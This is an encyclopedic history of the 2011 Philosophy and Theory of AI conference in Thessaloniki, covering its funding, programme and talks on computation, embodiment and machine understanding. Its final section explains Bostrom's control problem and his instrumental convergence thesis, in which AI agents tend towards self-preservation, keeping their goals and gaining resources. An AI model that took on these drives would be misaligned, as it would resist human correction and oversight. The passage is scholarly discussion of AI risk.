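# The founding of the Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI) conference and its first meeting in Thessaloniki, 2011

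## How the conference was founded: Vincent Müller, Anatolia College and the EUCog network

The philosopher Vincent C. Müller founded the Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI) conference series in 2011. It first met on 3 and 4 October of that year at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, Greece. The programme had 52 talks by philosophers, psychologists, computer scientists and roboticists. Many of the talks dealt with whether thinking is a kind of computation. A smaller group of speakers discussed machines more intelligent than people, the safety of such machines, and whether a machine could make moral decisions.

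The subject was about sixty years old by then. Alan Turing had asked in 1950 whether machines can think, and researchers usually date the field of artificial intelligence (AI) from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Philosophers argued from early on about what computers could do in principle, while AI researchers wrote programs that tested theories of reasoning and language.

Most of the surviving accounts of the Thessaloniki meeting are Müller's own. He signed the call for papers, wrote a conference report two weeks after the event and introduced the invited papers when they were published in 2012. The other sources are mainly the European Commission's records and the speakers' abstracts, and they matter most where Müller judges his own event.

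### Müller, the college and the network

In October 2011 Müller taught philosophy in Thessaloniki, held a research fellowship in Oxford and ran a European research network. His CV lists a post at Anatolia College from 1998 to 2019 and a James Martin Research Fellowship at the University of Oxford from 2011 to 2015. Anatolia College is a private, American-founded school in Pylaia, a suburb of Thessaloniki. Müller was professor of philosophy at its higher-education division, the American College of Thessaloniki (ACT).

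The network was EUCog, whose members worked on "artificial cognitive systems", the Commission's name for research on machines, often robots, that perceive, learn and act flexibly in the real world. In *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, Gomila and Müller (2012) defined a cognitive system more tightly as one that learns from its own experience and uses that knowledge flexibly to reach its own goals. A factory robot that repeats one fixed movement, however precisely, does not meet this definition.

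EUCog's second funded phase, EUCogII, was under way when PT-AI met. The project description on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, begins with a complaint: work on artificial cognitive systems suffered from "fragmentation and the lack of a clear agenda". The proposed cure was a community of several hundred European researchers, who would meet at about 30 events with over 1,000 participants and talk to people outside their own sub-fields. The work came in four packages:

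- "State of the art": map what the discipline had achieved, with an emphasis on how the parts fit together.
- "Challenges": formulate medium- and long-term problems that would give research a direction and a measure of success.
- "Education": set out aims and supply material for teaching programmes in cognitive systems, and run training events.
- "Outreach": hold members' meetings, workshops, summer schools and exchanges of students and staff.

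Applicants normally write these project descriptions, so the complaint about fragmentation is probably the network's own view and not an independent finding by the Commission.

The phase ran from 1 February 2009 to 31 January 2012, according to *EUCogII*, a copy of the Commission's project data on a private website. It cost €2,838,210, of which the Commission contributed €1,908,337. Müller's CV gives a slightly lower figure of €1.8 million, with €1.7 million of it at Anatolia College. The college was the coordinator, with seven partners: the universities of Skövde, Groningen, Bochum, Zurich, Sussex and the Balearic Islands, and the university hospital in Hamburg-Eppendorf. In an undated description of itself, EUCog put its membership at nearly 900 researchers.

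EUCogII was connected to PT-AI through funding, its coordinator and several of the speakers. PT-AI's home page thanked the EUCog network for "sponsoring" the conference, and EUCog regularly paid for meetings and workshops. Vincent Müller coordinated the network and chaired the conference, both at Anatolia College. Four of the 13 invited speakers came from EUCogII's partner universities: Tom Ziemke, who was Skövde's named contact for the project, Rolf Pfeifer of Zurich, Ron Chrisley of Sussex, and Antoni Gomila of the Balearic Islands, who wrote up the network's "challenges" with Müller.

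Neither the conference site nor the CORDIS entry gives the amount EUCogII paid or makes clear whether PT-AI counted as one of the network's 30 or so events. The Commission advertised the meeting in a CORDIS notice, *Conference on philosophy and theory of artificial intelligence, Thessaloniki, Greece*, which closely follows Müller's announcement and mentions no funder. It seems safest to call PT-AI a separate conference with EUCogII support. Müller took a similar approach to both PT-AI and the network, since each time he thought a field lacked an agenda and brought together people from different specialities to find one.

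EUCogII held its members' conference a week later, on 10 and 11 October, in Groningen, the Netherlands. Müller organised it with Tjeerd Andringa. *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments* (Müller 2012) gives the conference's theme as how artificial systems can pursue their goals in surroundings that nobody can fully anticipate. The meeting was about building such systems, but it is easy to confuse with PT-AI because the two events share a month, an organiser and a sponsor.

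### The call for papers and the classical view

Müller opened PT-AI's *Call for Papers* by claiming that "the agenda for the forthcoming years is in the air". The conference, he wrote, would try to set that agenda and gather many of the key players. He argued that older debates had been about whether AI is possible at all ("Can machines think?") or whether a machine can do some particular thing. Meanwhile, AI systems had improved enormously and spread into daily life. Yet there was "a sense that classical AI is inherently limited" and needed replacement or help from elsewhere, and his long list of alternatives included neural networks, statistical methods, robotics, dynamical systems and biology. He therefore thought it was time for a fresh look at the old problems. Philosophers could not do this alone, and the effort "must centrally involve AI researchers". He also wanted the meeting to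 lay the foundations of an international association, also called PT-AI, that would organise further events.

The call lists ethics, along with social science, among the disciplines that might supplement classical AI. On the conference's home page, Müller instead put "social and ethical issues" among the problems that the conference would examine.

The meaning of the call depends on the word "classical". In his *Introduction* (2012) to the invited papers, Müller defined the classical view as the thesis that cognition is computation over representations. A representation is an internal state that stands for something else, as a mark on a map stands for a station. Computation transforms such states step by step according to rules. On this view, someone planning a journey across town applies rules to internal symbols for streets, trains and times to derive a plan, which the body then carries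 out.

The rules depend only on the form of the symbols, not on what they are made of. Any system that applies the same rules to the same symbols therefore does the same thinking, whether it consists of nerve cells or transistors. A suitably programmed computer would then have cognition, not merely imitate it. So AI and cognitive science, the study of how minds work, have a single subject, or as Müller put it, are "two sides of the same coin". He thought this idea had originally prompted much of the philosophical interest in AI. The American philosopher John Haugeland had nicknamed the programme "good old-fashioned AI". He died in 2010, and the conference was dedicated to his memory.

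Müller listed the parts of the old consensus that he saw under threat: that computation is digital, that representation is crucial to cognition while a body, action and interaction are not, and that the difference between living and non-living agents is irrelevant. A critic can reject any one of these without rejecting the others. Advocates of embodiment, for example, hold that intelligence depends on a body that interacts with an environment, but some still accept that the embodied system computes.

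The complaint that classical AI was "limited" also had a technical side. Gomila and Müller described how classical researchers had stored knowledge as sentences in a formal logic and treated reasoning as a kind of theorem-proving. Two of the problems those researchers could not solve come up repeatedly in the Thessaloniki abstracts. The frame problem is how a system can work out which of the many things it knows are relevant, or have changed, when the situation changes, without checking them all. The grounding problem is how symbols come to mean anything to the system that uses them.

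It is harder to judge how widely researchers shared this sense of limitation. Müller had written that other methods must replace or supplement classical AI, but the Commission's editors weakened this in their notice, writing only that classical AI "needs to benefit from other methods and fields". Marcin Miłkowski, one of the speakers, maintained in his abstract that computational explanation was still the core of cognitive science despite the criticism. Müller conceded in 2012 that technical AI research had mostly moved on regardless of the theorists' worries. He added that its continued success had made people more willing to discuss human-level AI as a real possibility, which helps to explain why a conference about the troubles of classical AI included talks on superintelligence.

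### From the call to the programme

An early version of the call survives as Logic List Mailing Archive's *PT-AI 2011*. It lists four keynote speakers: Hubert Dreyfus, James Moor, Rolf Pfeifer and, marked "TBC" (to be confirmed), Michael Wheeler, a philosopher at the University of Stirling. EUCogII was the only body that Müller thanked for support in this version. The later version omits Wheeler without explanation, adds ten invited speakers and lists a second supporter, Oxford's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology.

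Anyone who wanted to give a talk had to submit an anonymous abstract of 500 to 1,000 words by 8 August 2011. Authors were to hear the result on 31 August and submit full papers in December. Nine of the programme committee's 30 members were also invited speakers, and seven others gave talks in the reviewed sections, including Mark Bishop of Goldsmiths and Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic of Mälardalen University. Such overlap is common at small conferences, and anonymity is the usual protection against favouritism.

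In his *Report for "The Reasoner"* (2011), a short account for a newsletter on reasoning research, Müller called the reviewing "rigorous" and "double blind", meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. The abstracts partly support the claim that it was double blind. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu left blanks in place of the names of their project, laboratory and funder, and the blanks remain in the published programme. Slawomir Nasuto and Bishop were less careful, mentioning that one of them had built a robot controlled by living nerve cells with a team at the University of Reading, which a reviewer in the field could easily have traced. Müller's own description is the only evidence that the reviewing was rigorous, since there is no figure for how many abstracts came in or how many the committee rejected.

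Attendance cost 80 euros, or 40 for students, and the price included the conference dinner. PT-AI closed registration on 27 September. The fees were low, and the sponsors presumably made that possible. The home page has two kinds of sponsor. EUCog and the Oxford programme appear under thanks for "sponsoring", which in context means money. Four learned societies appear as academic sponsors, an arrangement in which a society typically lends its name:

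- the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)
- the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM-SIGART)
- the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP)
- the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence (ECCAI)

When the later call went out, AAAI and ACM had not yet agreed to be sponsors. In his report, Müller listed all six sponsors together without separating the two that paid from the four societies, so a reader who knows only that list could think the conference was better funded than it was. Müller also had a position at the host college and at both paying sponsors, but not at the four societies. He coordinated EUCogII and gave the Oxford programme as one of his affiliations.

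The timetable in PT-AI's *Program* (2011) dates from the day before the opening, so it shows Müller's plan and may differ in places from what happened. Three one-hour keynotes took place in the amphitheatre of ACT's new building. The ten invited talks lasted 45 minutes each and ran two at a time. The 39 section talks, which had passed review, lasted 30 minutes each and ran in three parallel rooms: 12 on Monday morning, 12 on Monday afternoon and 15 on Tuesday. Speakers were to leave about a third of their time for discussion. On Monday, buses left the seafront at 8:45 a.m. and made the return trip at 9:30 p.m.

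That makes 52 talks in total. Müller reported 52 "speakers", but Joscha Bach and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, each gave two section talks, and many other talks had several authors. Because so many talks ran in parallel, nobody could have heard more than 21 of them in full.

These were the 13 invited people:

| Speaker | Affiliation | Field | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubert Dreyfus | University of California, Berkeley | Philosophy; phenomenology and the critique of AI | Keynote |
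| Rolf Pfeifer | University of Zurich | Robotics and embodied AI | Keynote |
| James H. Moor | Dartmouth College | Philosophy; computer ethics | Keynote |
| Mark H. Bickhard | Lehigh University | Psychology and philosophy of mind | Invited |
| Brian Cantwell Smith | University of Toronto | Computer science and philosophy of computation | Invited |
| Antoni Gomila | University of the Balearic Islands | Philosophy of psychology | Invited |
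| Oron Shagrir | Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Philosophy of computation and cognitive science | Invited |
| Aaron Sloman | University of Birmingham | AI and philosophy | Invited |
| J. Kevin O'Regan | CNRS, Paris | Psychology of perception | Invited |
| Tom Ziemke | University of Skövde | Cognitive science and robotics | Invited |
| Ron Chrisley | University of Sussex | Philosophy of cognitive science; machine consciousness | Invited |
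| Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford | Philosophy; future technology and its risks | Invited |
| Matthias Scheutz | Tufts University | AI and human-robot interaction | Invited |

Müller wrote afterwards that most of the "who is who" of the field had attended, and that a third of the participants came from outside Europe. The list of invited speakers partly supports the first claim. In his 2012 introduction he named four philosophers who had worked on the classical problems of AI: Dreyfus, John Searle, Haugeland and Daniel Dennett. Haugeland was dead, and of the other three only Dreyfus was on the programme. According to the call, AI researchers were meant to be at the centre, but they were a minority of the invited speakers. Pfeifer, Scheutz and Ziemke worked with robots, and Sloman and Cantwell Smith had long careers in AI or computer science. The remaining eight were philosophers or psychologists.

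The 2011 section of the PT-AI website lists a page of participant feedback, a press release in Greek from Anatolia College and an article in the newspaper *Avriani*. The fullest account of the two days is Müller's report, in which he admitted that "organizers see little of their own conferences".

### The symposium and the PhiloWeb workshop

Besides the 52 talks, Müller planned a small symposium for the invited speakers to discuss the field's agenda. According to PT-AI's *Workshops*, they were to stay on after the last keynote and meet for two hours on Tuesday evening and three on Wednesday morning. Tuesday's theme was "What is the agenda for the philosophy and theory of AI now?" In the notes for it, Müller quoted his own opening line about the agenda in the air and said he had put it "somewhat optimistically". He wrote that the original central issue had been whether intelligent cognition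 in humans and machines results from computation over representations, and asked what the issue was now.

Wednesday's session, open only to the invited speakers, was for discussing the central issues of the day. Müller suggested computation, representation, embodiment, the frame problem, ethics and consciousness, but the choice was to depend on what the group decided on Tuesday. This was the only part of the programme designed to produce an agenda directly. The conference website includes the session's timetable but has no page for its conclusions.

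PhiloWeb 2011, the Second International Symposium on the Web and Philosophy, took place in another building on campus on Wednesday 5 October. Harry Halpin and Alexandre Monnin organised it as one of the special workshops for which the conference's call for papers had invited proposals. It had its own deadline of 15 September and its own programme committee, which included Wheeler, the keynote speaker who was no longer on the main programme. Participants paid the PT-AI fee and could attend the whole conference.

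*PhiloWeb 2011*, a workshop announcement on the website of IRI, a research institute at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, asks what the Web does to philosophical ideas of language, intelligence and embodiment. It suggests that the attempt to replicate human intelligence in a machine might already be out of date, and that AI should instead study how the Web can amplify the intelligence people have. That would have been a different agenda from any in Müller's call. The workshop ran from ten until five, and its first three hours overlapped with the symposium, so the invited speakers could not have attended both during that time.

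## The talks on whether thinking is computation

In his conference report, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence, 3–4 October* (2011), published in *The Reasoner*, Müller sorted the participants into two camps. One takes certain mental properties, perhaps consciousness or a grasp of meaning, to be necessary for intelligence and asks whether and how an artificial system could have them. The other asks how to get more intelligent behaviour out of machines without aiming at a mind. The first camp thinks AI and cognitive science have a single subject, as on the classical view, while the second thinks the two fields are only loosely connected.

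Müller placed much of the discussion in the first camp, especially discussion of what should follow the "demise" of the view that cognition is symbol manipulation. The abstracts show a similar focus, but his word "demise" is harder to defend, since he also reported that a considerable group of speakers kept the classical approach or wanted to combine it with something else. He named Bringsjord, Bach, Gomila and Miłkowski. Some speakers also fit his camps poorly. He put Pfeifer in both, and he put Aaron Sloman in the second, although Sloman's abstract is largely about the kinds of minds that evolution has produced and why.

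### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, who had been criticising AI since the 1960s, opened the conference with a keynote called "Are we there yet? And is it what we expected?" He warned against what he called the first-step fallacy, which is taking an early success as evidence that the remaining steps are feasible too. In the printed version, *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He compared the fallacy to climbing a hill and concluding that one will reach the sky by carrying on. The first steps may give no hint of a serious problem ahead.

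Dreyfus held that AI researchers of the 1960s were, without realising it, trying to find the features, rules and representations that would turn rationalist philosophy into a research programme. Rationalists in this sense think that understanding a situation means applying explicit principles to facts about it. He thought that skilled people mostly respond to a situation directly, through bodily habits, without consulting those facts. A program that has only facts and rules runs into the frame problem, because it needs more rules to determine which facts are relevant, and then further rules for applying those.

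The works Dreyfus cited cover about fifty years. The earliest is a 1958 paper in which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Later ones include Douglas Lenat's account of his project to write down common sense for a computer, and Rodney Brooks's "From earwigs to humans", on moving from insect-like robots to a humanoid. Brooks had rejected internal representations, so Dreyfus was also looking beyond classical AI. His most recent target was excitement about the "singularity", the point at which machines surpass human intelligence. He saw this excitement as a religious hope for eternal life in digital form.

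The warning is hard to dispute as a point about inference, but Dreyfus went further and wrote that there is "no reason to think that we are making progress towards AI". This follows only if early success is the sole evidence. A researcher who can explain why a method should keep working has another reason for optimism, and that explanation has to be judged on its merits. In his 2012 introduction, Müller drew the more modest lesson that it is risky to ignore the basic problems "because our systems are getting better anyway".

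Dreyfus also met some disagreement from people who shared most of his outlook. In his abstract for PT-AI, Massimiliano Cappuccio accepted that skilled people cope with a situation without a full internal description of it, but he disputed Dreyfus's claim that they switch between situations without any representation at all. Skilled performers often go through a fixed routine before they start, as when a tennis player bounces the ball before serving. Cappuccio argued that such a gesture is a minimal representation, because it refers to a favourable situation that does not exist yet and helps to bring that situation about.

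### Pfeifer's robots and the critics of embodiment

Rolf Pfeifer gave the evening keynote, "Embodiment - powerful explanations and better robots". His argument for embodiment drew on robots whose bodies do work that a classical designer would have left to the program. One of these is Puppy, a four-legged running robot he described in papers with Fumiya Iida. Its motors only swing the legs back and forth in a steady rhythm. The leg springs, the body's weight and friction with the ground turn this swinging into a running gait, without a program working out where each foot should land.

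Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic summarised the wider theory in her abstract. Robotics had long treated the body and its control separately, a habit she traced to Descartes. Pfeifer instead held that cognition results from the interaction of brain, body and environment. Movement also helps perception by giving structure to the incoming data. A robot that turns a cup in its hand receives a regular series of changing views, which are easier to learn from than unrelated snapshots. Dodig-Crnkovic also counted the bodily processes as a natural and unconventional kind of computation, a view that many supporters of embodiment would resist.

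Puppy is good evidence that running takes less calculation than engineers had assumed, but much weaker evidence about planning a journey or proving a theorem. Sloman made this limitation the theme of his talk the next morning, "The deep, barely noticed, consequences of embodiment". He added in brackets that it would criticise "most embodiment theorists".

Sloman began with how living things use information. The earliest and most obvious use is to guide moment-to-moment behaviour in response to the senses, which may be enough for a microbe in a chemical soup. As bodies and surroundings grew more complex, some species came to need information about the past, distant places, possible futures and what other individuals were thinking. They also had to manage their own thinking, for instance by choosing between conflicting motives. Sloman linked the ability to think about what is merely possible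 to human mathematics. He complained of a fashion among some researchers for writing as if only moment-to-moment control mattered. He still thought embodiment was important, but took it to mean being located in a large and partly intelligible universe, of which the immediate environment is "a tiny fragment".

Joscha Bach, who worked on computer models of the mind, criticised a related view in "Enactivism considered harmful". Enactivists think cognition consists of an organism's active dealings with its environment, and radical enactivists try to explain it without any internal representations. Bach warned that radical enactivism could damage cognitive science much as behaviourism had damaged psychology. Behaviourists had studied only observable behaviour and so had little to say about what goes on inside a person. Bach's abstract is only a few sentences long and does not include the argument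 for this comparison.

Harry Halpin, one of the PhiloWeb organisers, gave an example that helps show what worried both men. Someone who has never been to France can think about the Eiffel Tower, plan a visit and book a plane ticket. The tower is not acting on the person's senses, yet thinking about it changes what the person does. Halpin believed that representations could be reconciled with embodiment, and the example is a problem only for those who want to drop representations entirely.

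### Gomila on whether thought is systematic

Antoni Gomila went after one of the best arguments for the classical view. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had put it forward in 1988, starting from the observation that abilities to think come in families. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity. Gomila set out the argument as two premises:

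1. Cognition is systematic.
2. The only remotely plausible explanation is that minds have a classical architecture, with language-like symbols and rules for drawing inferences from them.

It would follow that minds have such an architecture. The second premise is attractive because symbols explain the pattern easily. If a mind has separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, and can combine them in one order, it can also combine them in the other. For years the opposition came from connectionists, who model the mind as a network of many simple connected units. They accepted the first premise and tried to show that networks could be systematic too.

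Gomila rejected the first premise. He agreed that human thought is sometimes systematic but denied that cognition in general is. He found no evidence for researchers' assumption that non-human primates and infants who cannot yet speak think systematically, and some evidence against it. An animal may respond to a complex feature of its surroundings in one task without being able to recombine that information freely for other tasks. He argued that all the good evidence for systematicity comes from language. Children also learn to build sentences such as "Anna thinks that the shop is shut" before they attribute beliefs to other people. Even language is not perfectly systematic, because what a word contributes to a sentence depends on context, as "open" does in "open a door" and "open a meeting".

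Gomila concluded that the mind has two levels. The basic level consists of sensing and acting, and dynamical models describe it better than symbols do. Language then makes a second level possible, where something like symbols and rules appears. His account reverses other "dual" theories, which had put the classical architecture at the basic level.

The evidence about infants and primates is the most open to challenge, because it is difficult to test for systematic thought in a creature that cannot speak. Gomila's concession about language also lets his opponents keep much of their position. If adults who can speak do reason with something like symbols, the classical account could still be roughly right about planning, argument and mathematics, which classical AI researchers had tried hardest to reproduce.

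### Shagrir's circuit with two computations

While Gomila spoke, Oron Shagrir was in another building challenging a different defence of the classical view. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that the right kind of computational structure is sufficient for having a mind. He made this argument in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), which he wrote in 1993 and which philosophers cited widely before it appeared in a journal.

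Applying this thesis requires knowing when a physical object implements a computation. Hilary Putnam had argued that almost every object implements every computation of a simple kind. For example, a machine might pass through the states ABABABA. A rock also changes slightly from minute to minute, so it passes through seven physical states between 12:00 and 12:06. If we label the first, third, fifth and seventh states "A" and the others "B", the rock has run the machine's program. If such labelling were enough to implement a computation, the thesis would imply that rocks have minds.

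Chalmers replied that the object must also behave correctly in the cases that did not arise, and that for a complex computation its parts must have a matching complexity. A rock meets neither condition. In Thessaloniki, Peter Bokulich made a similar reply to John Searle's suggestion that one could treat the molecules in a wall as running a word processor.

Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, the printed version of his talk, accepted Chalmers's reply but argued that a smaller version of the problem survives it. Take an electrical component with two inputs and one output. Each can be low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5 volts) or high (5 to 10 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case. An engineer can decide that only a high voltage counts as 1, or that middle and high voltages both do:

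| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

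The component computes AND in the third column, giving 1 only when both inputs are 1, and OR in the fourth, giving 1 when at least one input is 1. Both ways of reading the voltages meet Chalmers's conditions because, unlike Putnam's labels for the rock, they are consistent and hold for every possible input.

Shagrir then described another component of this kind, which computes AND on both readings. Four components, alternating between the two types, therefore perform four ANDs on one reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. He argued that someone could in principle build a much larger system that implements the computation sufficient for a mind and, with the same parts, a second computation just as complex, which might be sufficient for another mind. He admitted that he had no mathematical proof, partly because nobody knows what computation a mind would require.

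Chalmers had already accepted that one piece of matter could have two minds, and gave the example of a future computer running two AI programs at once. In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012), Shagrir argued that the consequences are worse than this suggests, because the result creates problems about knowledge, threatens the idea that the mental depends on the physical, and weakens the claim that computation is the foundation for a science of the mind. The extra mind would be deluded about the world and have no effect on what the body does, so it is unclear how anybody could rule out being such a mind.

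A defender of Chalmers could try to tighten the definition of implementation. Matthias Scheutz, another invited speaker, had proposed fixing in advance which physical states count as the same and limiting how complex the implemented computation may be. Shagrir answered that his component passes that test, because a full description of its three voltage levels entails both the AND and the OR. The defender could add that a mind goes only with the fullest description, but Shagrir pointed out that people would then lose their minds if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two. The defender could also specify the physical inputs and outputs, but then a robot with metal arms could never be mentally equivalent to a human.

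A more promising response is to include the system's causal connections with its surroundings. Shagrir called this a viable position, but taking it means giving up the thesis that structure alone is sufficient. His argument therefore allows that minds may compute. He thanked the Thessaloniki audience for a "lively and thorough discussion", one of the few comments on the talks from someone other than the organiser. Shagrir (2022) later used the same kind of example in *The Nature of Physical Computation* to argue that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent.

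### Feeling and understanding in robots

J. Kevin O'Regan's "How to make a robot that feels" addressed qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Many think that any scientific account of the brain would leave unexplained why experience feels like anything. O'Regan proposed to redefine a feel as a way of interacting with the world. On this approach, the softness of a sponge is how it gives when one presses it. Since a robot can interact with sponges, he saw no obstacle to building one that feels.

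Anthony Morse explained the sensorimotor theory behind this in more detail. It holds that perceiving something largely means predicting how one's sensations would change if one acted. Seeing that an object is round, for example, means expecting its outline to change in a certain way as one moves one's head. Morse liked the theory, partly because the same method would work for sight, hearing and every other sense, but he thought it suffered from the frame problem. A robot facing an unfamiliar object could imagine endlessly many actions and would have no way of knowing which would reveal what the object is. Morse suggested that a quick first analysis of visual features could narrow the choice to a few simple actions, which would then guide a closer look, although sensorimotor theorists had defined their view in opposition to this kind of feature analysis.

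Morse's repair concerns perception and does not change the claim about feeling. O'Regan closes the gap by redefining feeling, but a sceptic can accept his whole description of how people handle sponges and still ask why handling them feels like something. Ron Chrisley, who spoke next in the same room, was more cautious. He thought that whether qualia exist in a purely physical world was an open empirical question, and proposed building artificial systems that might have them. Working with these systems could improve people's concepts, which would help them build better systems and perhaps eventually ask better questions.

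Slawomir Nasuto and Mark Bishop had argued the day before that no robot running a program understands anything. They relied on Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980. Searle imagined himself in a room, following a rule book to answer written questions in Chinese. His answers are perfect, yet he understands no Chinese, and he concluded that a computer following a program doesn't understand anything either. Many roboticists hoped to avoid this conclusion by giving the program a body with sensors. Nasuto and Bishop replied that if this were enough, any modern car with sensors and an on-board computer would have genuine mental states.

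In their view, such machines lack needs of their own. Animals act because they have to stay alive, whereas a robot's goals come from its engineers and users. Adding more sensors ties a robot's symbols more closely to the outside world, but not to internal bodily states like hunger. To illustrate this, they imagined someone locking the door of the Chinese room and waiting. Searle can answer any question about the people outside, but he cannot tell them in Chinese that he is starving.

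This raises a difficulty about robots controlled by cultures of living nerve cells, like the one from Reading, because living cells do have a metabolism. Nasuto and Bishop conceded that the usual arguments against robots do not obviously apply to these hybrids, but maintained that they too fail to understand. They extended the claim to "zombie" mice, living animals whose bodies an experimenter controls by influencing their brains. In their abstract they state this conclusion without giving the argument. They would need to explain why having living parts is not enough when being alive was supposed to make the difference.

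In a second talk, with the Oxford physicist Bob Coecke, they looked for a more realistic Chinese room. Coecke had invented a language of diagrams for quantum physics that makes many complicated calculations easy. They suggested that someone who had mastered its rules might derive interesting new results without knowing any quantum physics. The example supports Searle's intuition that one can follow rules without understanding, but it does not address a common objection, that the understanding might belong to the whole system of person and rules.

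### Machine learning in the programme

None of the 52 talk titles contains the word "learning", although Müller's call had listed neural networks and statistical methods among the alternatives to classical AI. A few speakers touched on the subject. David Davenport recommended connectionist networks as the best explanation of human cognition and hoped that they might make the ordinary digital computer "a relic of history" within fifty years, but he said traditional networks could not yet do everything a mind does and would need loops or units with a memory. The philosophers largely passed over the method that was about to dominate AI. One year after the meeting, a deep neural network won the main international image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

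One talk, by Tijn van der Zant, Matthijs Kouw and Lambert Schomaker, was titled "Generative Artificial Intelligence". They used "generative" in contrast to "analytic", not in today's sense of systems that learn from large collections of text, images or sound and produce more of the same. They wrote that scientists have traditionally taken things apart to understand them, but that one of the most important outcomes of science is the formation of useful new structures in matter and energy. They borrowed their vocabulary from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Manuel De Landa.

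In a talk on consciousness, Antoine van de Ven used the term "generative models" in a sense closer to the modern one. He meant neural networks in which signals also travel down from the higher levels, producing activity as if it had come from the senses, as happens in dreams. His example was deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning. He predicted that machines without such models would probably never have human-like consciousness.

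The later success of neural networks also affects Dreyfus's warning. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart distinguished AI researchers who used logic and symbols from those who used statistics and modelled the brain. His complaint about rationalist philosophy was aimed at the first group. In 2011 Bringsjord and Govindarajulu wrote that no machine conversed as well as a bright toddler. Large neural networks now do so easily, without hand-written rules of the kind Dreyfus criticised, which counts strongly against his claim that there was no reason to see progress towards AI. The reasoning he called a first-step fallacy is still fallacious, and *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), a paper on the false statements that these networks produce, cites his *A History of First Step Fallacies*.

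## The talks on superintelligence, AI safety and machine ethics

In his keynote, Dreyfus treated the hope for machines that surpass human intelligence as a kind of religion. Nick Bostrom's invited talk, a section talk by Stuart Armstrong and two by Roman Yampolskiy treated such machines as a danger to prepare for. These four talks made up about 8% of the programme. Four more covered related subjects. Anders Sandberg spoke about copying a human brain in software, James Moor about robots and ethics, David Anderson about the moral status of machines, and Matthias Scheutz about how to tell whether a machine has a mind. Together, the eight talks made up only 15% of the programme.

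Bostrom, Sandberg and Armstrong came from Oxford, and Yampolskiy from the University of Louisville in Kentucky. Müller was affiliated with Oxford's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, a sponsor of the conference, and this connection probably helped to bring the subject to Thessaloniki. The inference is stronger for Bostrom, whom Müller could invite directly, than for the other three, whose abstracts had to pass anonymous review.

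Attendees could hear most of these talks in one day. On Tuesday, Yampolskiy, Armstrong and Anderson spoke one after another in the same room, with Sandberg as chair, and Bostrom and Moor followed after lunch. Scheutz's talk was at the same time as Bostrom's.

### Bostrom on intelligence and goals

Bostrom's talk was titled "Superintelligence: The Control Problem". A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field of interest, and the control problem is how people could keep one from acting against their wishes. The programme gives "to be announced" in place of an abstract. Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) is about how an artificial agent's intelligence relates to its goals, which helps explain why there might be a control problem.

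Bostrom defended two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. He used "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to reach a goal.

Bostrom thought people find this surprising because they expect any intelligent being to have motives like theirs. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, because it would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal could be to calculate the decimals of pi or count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and he thought such a goal would be easier to build in than human values.

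David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a very intelligent machine could have every correct belief about what is worthwhile, including that counting sand is pointless, and still go on counting. Bostrom welcomed this support but did not rely on it, because even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might never acquire them, or might have another desire strong enough to override them.

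Bostrom gave a similar answer about moral facts. He said that such facts may exist, and that anybody who fully understands them may have to act on them, but that understanding them might require some ability other than skill at planning. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

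The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also a claim about which minds are possible, and Bostrom added in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be hard in practice.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Bostrom discussed five:

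- Self-preservation: an agent can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist.
- Keeping the same final goal: if the goal changes, the agent will stop working towards the present one.
- Better thinking: an agent that reasons well and knows more makes better decisions.
- Better technology: efficient methods produce more of the desired result from the same materials.
- More resources: matter and energy are useful for almost any project.

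These tendencies have exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its goal so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, and one with reliable advisers might not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom mentioned the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

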